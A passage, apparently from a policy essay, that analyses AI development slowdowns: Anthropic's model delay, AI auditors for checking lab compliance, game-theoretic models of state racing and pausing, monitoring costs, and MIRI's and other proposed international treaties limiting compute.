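The accord is broad but shallow, while Anthropic's delay is deeper but narrow. Barrett predicted that treaties would face this choice. It is too early to say how rivals will respond to the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any other lab will do the same. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI's ability to improve itself for a leap in its Gemini models, which doesn't suggest that the lab is about to stop using AI for that purpose.

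It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Parekh notes that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors had expected rivals to take its customers during those six weeks, the shares should have fallen. Investors may have thought the delay was short or welcomed a more secure model, but share prices also often move for unrelated reasons.

Amodei hopes that a careful lab will also make others more careful, which would be the opposite of leakage. He says that when recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic for one of its safety practices, the rivals became more interested in that practice. But he admits that this effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic's example encourages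 other labs to race as well as to be careful. He also thinks even Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

### What could an AI broker have added?

The labs did not need help to find one another or to learn that they all favoured a slowdown. Their leaders said so publicly within days, and three of the companies were already in contact. If talking had been the main difficulty, the labs should have achieved more that autumn.

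They did lack precise terms. "Slower" could mean a later training run, a longer wait before using a new model for research, or a cap on computing power. The sealed AI mediator described earlier could look for terms that every lab would accept.

But a confidential mediator could make the legal problem worse. The consumers' lawyers built their case on public statements, and they would probably be even more suspicious of a secret program that competitors used to agree to improve their products more slowly. A mediator run by a government agency under published rules might be safer, though the agency would first have to want an agreement.

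Checking compliance is a more promising use of AI. A confidential AI auditor could confirm that a lab had not used a new model for research during the waiting period. It could do some of the work that Amodei assigns to human evaluators, and it might work fast enough to limit a cheat's gain, which in the example is 12 after one month and 24 after two.

The auditor would need to be careful about what it reports. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how close they are to one another, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The auditor could take both results into account by telling everyone whether each lab is keeping to the limit but not which lab is ahead. A lab that was slightly behind would then not learn how close it was, so it would have less reason to think that cutting corners would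 win the race.

A broker might also have collected conditional promises from labs willing to slow down if their rivals did. But to bind the labs, it would need control of their computers or money, and competitors who agreed to hand over that control would risk an antitrust case. A law could impose the same slowdown with ordinary fines.

In September 2026 the labs lacked a government willing to pass such a law, and better software would not have changed that. If Congress adopts a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, regulators will have to find out what each lab is doing with its newest model, and an AI auditor could be very useful to them. Without a law, the auditor might only be able to report to four careful labs that the fifth was still racing.

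## Would a treaty between states to limit AI hold together?

A national law can slow every lab in one country, but it doesn't bind foreign rivals, and the wrong kind of law could make a catastrophe more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If both race, the global chance of catastrophe is 80%. It rises to 87% if the leader makes its researchers use older AI models, a rule much like the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The rule makes the leader's own development slightly safer, but it also delays the leader in the final stage, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with a dangerous system of its own.

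An early pause works much better in the model. If the leader spends the first 12 months only on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% that Gan calculates if both countries pause. But the follower would overtake the leader if the pause lasted any longer, so a longer one needs the follower's cooperation. A joint pause of two years reduces the chance to 7%.

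These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a two-year joint pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 79%.

### When would both states rather pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If the AI stays under control, the winning state gets 1 and, in the harshest version of the model, the losing state gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, which harms both states by an amount C. A state that pauses creates no such danger and can still win, though it is less likely to.

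The result depends mainly on C and on how far ahead one state is. The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix. The 0.2 lead is slightly larger than the 0.15 advantage a state gains by racing while its rival pauses.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Stable outcome between equals | Stable outcome if one state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause, or both race | Only the leader pauses |
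| 5 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Between equal states, a joint pause becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, but until C reaches about 8.9, each state would still race if it expected the other to. This is the coordination game described earlier, in which a go-between could bring about a pause by reassuring both sides. Above 8.9, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does.

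If one state has a clear lead, it will probably win even if it pauses, so it has little reason to accept the risk of racing. The follower will probably lose unless it races. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses and the follower doesn't. Above 3.6 the follower pauses too, and there is no trust problem to solve because it can count on the leader to pause.

Pausing also becomes more attractive when losing is less bad. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a joint pause between equals is stable from a C of about 0.8. Doubling what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty has almost the same effect. In their formulas, this variable measures how much the race depends on luck, and more luck makes a small advantage in speed less valuable. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas somebody always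 wins.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The most hopeful result, that each state might pause whatever its rival does, depends on the generous assumption that a paused state can still win. When two states are equal and only one races, the paused state has an 18% chance of winning safely. If a paused state could never beat a racing one, pausing alone would give up any chance of winning and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Racing would then be the better reply to a racing rival, however large C was. A joint pause would still be stable if C was above about 2.3, but so would a race, and the two states would always need to trust each other to pause.

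The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, equal states would need a C of about 2.9 before a joint pause was stable.

Roussel and colleagues also let each state choose only once, so no state can promise to pause and then cheat. They expect that adding more states would make a joint pause harder to sustain. They note that governments may disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, which their model leaves out.

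They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The polls measure how many people are worried, whereas C depends on how much worse a government thinks a catastrophe would be than losing to its rival. So the model explains what would have to change, but there is less support for the claim that it has changed.

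### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's model allows for cheating. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, whose ideas account for 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

During a joint pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep buying chips, and in the example their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster, so the leader has less time to discover it and restart its own research.

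Gan then works out how much monitoring the two countries would need and how much they would pay for. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, before paying for monitoring, and 1.0 from a race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts. Compared with keeping to the pause, it gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it.

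Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. In the example, that pays for enough monitoring to discover a secret project after 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches 32% after 6.89 months. Gan calls this period the critical window. If the follower can catch up in less time, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

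| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value to each country after paying for monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

A race is worth 1.00, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. A government that watched only the gap in capability would get no warning, because the gap would not have changed.

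### What is cheaper monitoring worth?

Most claims about AI brokers are hard to quantify, but Gan's example shows how many more months the agreement holds when monitoring is cheaper. The table shows the last month in which the agreement holds under different terms.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month it holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
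| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never holds |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| The leader needs a month to respond | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |

If AI inspectors halved the cost of monitoring, the agreement would last almost 13 months longer. That would effectively cover the whole three-year pause in the example, because a secret project that began after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause was due to end.

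Matched safety research helps in a different way, by making the joint pause less dangerous. This raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

Each month that the leader takes to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. An AI system that quickly discovered a secret project would therefore be much less useful if governments spent two months arguing about the evidence.

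Cheaper monitoring matters even more between close rivals. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and nothing to learn from it, would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a rival could not begin at the original cost of monitoring. It could begin if that cost were halved, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

Deterrence is also a low standard. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If both governments wanted a 90% chance of discovering a secret project in time, they would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and its cost would have to fall by at least 71% before they were willing to pay for it.

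The example includes only the financial cost of monitoring, not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. A confidential AI inspector could reduce that risk too, but Gan's figures don't show by how much.

### How seriously should anyone take the dates?

The dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Small changes to the inputs can move the dates a long way. The example assumes that two countries in an open race would end up with equal control over the outcome. If the leader expected 60% of the control instead of 50%, the follower would have more reason to cheat, and the agreement would hold only until month 2.9.

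The example also uses a lower risk of catastrophe than the rest of Gan's model. With the model's own risks, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. If the risk from racing is much lower, at about 28%, the agreement fails almost immediately because a pause is worth less.

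Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full three years while the follower cheated would still finish first after restarting. The agreement could therefore last longer if governments cared only about who finished first.

The mechanism is easier to believe than the dates because, whatever the exact numbers, a secret project can move faster if computing power keeps growing during a pause. Limiting the growth in chips as well as their use would slow this process and is an important part of one proposed treaty.

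### Who would have to join?

That proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt development, possibly for decades.

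The proposed treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that many. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 advanced chips to a monitored site; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

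The United States and China would start the treaty and run its council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries would join later. In a separate post about countries that stay out, MIRI says Taiwan and the Netherlands would be important members because of their role in the chip industry.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic treaty. Developers could go beyond a set amount of computing power if they accepted strict audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project that was too dangerous.

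In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) focuses on how an agreement should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China accept a limit on the computing power used for training, while some weaker countries stay out.

| Proposal | Who must join | What outsiders lose | How a country gets free of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, with MIRI's coalition plan | The United States and China first, then ideally everyone | Advanced chips, chip-making equipment and AI sales to members; they also risk sabotage or attack if they pursue superintelligence | It can leave after 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters |
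| Scholefield and colleagues | Ideally the United States and China, to attract others | Possibly trade in AI products with members | Its developers can continue when auditors find the risk acceptable |
| Finke | NATO countries and China | No fixed penalty, but members would press them to sign | The limits last five years unless members extend them; a country can leave early after four months' notice |

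The trade penalty in the second row comes from an earlier proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review. An international body would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

### Could chips work like the ozone trade ban?

A trade ban works best when members control most of the market, and the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of ozone-destroying chemicals was. MIRI points out that Nvidia and other American companies design most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. China is trying to build its own supply chain. If China, the United States and their close allies belonged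 to the treaty, outsiders could not easily make competitive chips, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out.

MIRI's plan also offers rewards. Members could use the coalition's supervised computers for purposes such as medical research, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. This would play much the same role as the Montreal Protocol's fund.

Members would also have good reason to carry out the threat. Refusing to sell chips costs their companies money, but selling them could help an outsider build something that endangers everyone. Countries don't have this motive when they impose an ordinary tariff on free riders, because the goods it keeps out are usually harmless.

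However, people could keep their refrigerators under the ozone treaty, because there were substitutes for the banned chemicals. A treaty that stopped the development of superintelligence would leave members with today's models and specialised AI, but nothing to replace the economic growth or scientific discoveries they had hoped superintelligence would bring.

Unlike refrigerants, AI also has military value. A government that fears its rival will not be satisfied with supervised access to a medical model. The coalition would have to convince it that the rival had stopped, which is much harder than supplying a new coolant.

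The third difference is that, by MIRI's reasoning, a single reckless AI project outside the treaty could cause disaster and make everyone else's restraint worthless. If a small country had gone on making ozone-destroying chemicals, the ozone layer would have recovered more slowly, but the other countries' efforts would still have done some good.

Free riding could be less attractive if a pause works only when every country takes part, because a country that kept racing couldn't benefit from the others' restraint. Suppose ten countries can build dangerous AI. Each gives up 2.5 by pausing and gains 10, but only if all ten pause. A country that refuses keeps the 2.5 but loses the 10, so it does better to join if it expects the others to.

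But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will consider only the 2.5 it loses by joining. If it refuses, the other nine have no reason to continue, and the treaty collapses. The nine can bring it in with a sanction that would make it lose more than 2.5 by staying out. Since each of them would gain 7.5 from a complete pause, they should be willing to give up a lot to make that sanction work. This supports the case for strong penalties, but it also means that the treaty will collapse if even one sceptical government can withstand them.

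Some governments can withstand severe sanctions. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite them. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow treaty members to use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against projects to build superintelligence. Threatening to bomb a data centre might deter a weak country, but the threat would be much less believable, and far more dangerous, against a country with nuclear weapons.

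### How long could chip controls work?

Unlike refrigerants, AI gets much easier to make each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that once needed 16 chips would need less than one after three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers, or the treaty would have to stop the research that makes training more efficient.

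The draft does restrict such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so they think interviews and whistleblowers could help reveal secret work. Such monitoring would still be far more intrusive than anything in the Montreal Protocol. MIRI wants researchers who move to countries outside the treaty to know that member states might arrest them.

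Chip controls may also be less effective than they look while a rival can still copy ideas. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to only 13.3. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens that time to 14.9 months. In that example, better security at the leader's labs delays the follower more than chip controls do.

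Neither measure would hold the founding agreement together. Chip controls put pressure on other countries only if the United States and China cooperate, and either of those two would already have a large stock of chips if it cheated or left. Under the draft, the council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would run its own intelligence operations to check on the other. Their agreement would therefore depend on the conditions in the two models: whether each government fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win, and whether it can discover cheating in time.

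### Leaving the treaty

Finke examined the exit terms of several arms-control and environmental treaties. None set out the conditions under which members could agree that the job was done and end the treaty. Most dealt instead with early withdrawal. Many let a country leave if it judged that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles since 1972.

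An AI treaty needs some way to end, since its members would be giving up large benefits. For the ozone layer, research came before restrictions. Finke thinks AI develops too fast for that, so he would impose the limits immediately and create an organisation to work out when members could safely relax them. If members had not agreed on the organisation's conditions for relaxing the limits after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or end them.

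If the treaty allowed it, developers could prepare for a fixed end date by stockpiling chips and planning large training runs for the day the limits expire. A five-year pause would also last far beyond month 18.9 in Gan's example, so it would probably need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on chips, or both.

The proposals differ on how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken roughly that long. If an outsider suddenly started building one, members should be free to respond before it was ready. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

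Twelve months' notice, as in the MIRI draft, gives the remaining members longer to prepare, but it helps only if the departing country keeps to the limits until it leaves. A government that wanted a head start could begin a secret project before announcing its withdrawal, so good monitoring would still matter more than a long notice period.

The draft's more unusual condition is that a departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A country that did so would gain little advantage in the race by leaving. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first.

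Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's monitored chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Software could then enforce the agreement directly, which it can't do for most promises between governments. But the technology is still at an early stage, and each government would have to trust its rival not to switch off its data centres during an unrelated crisis.
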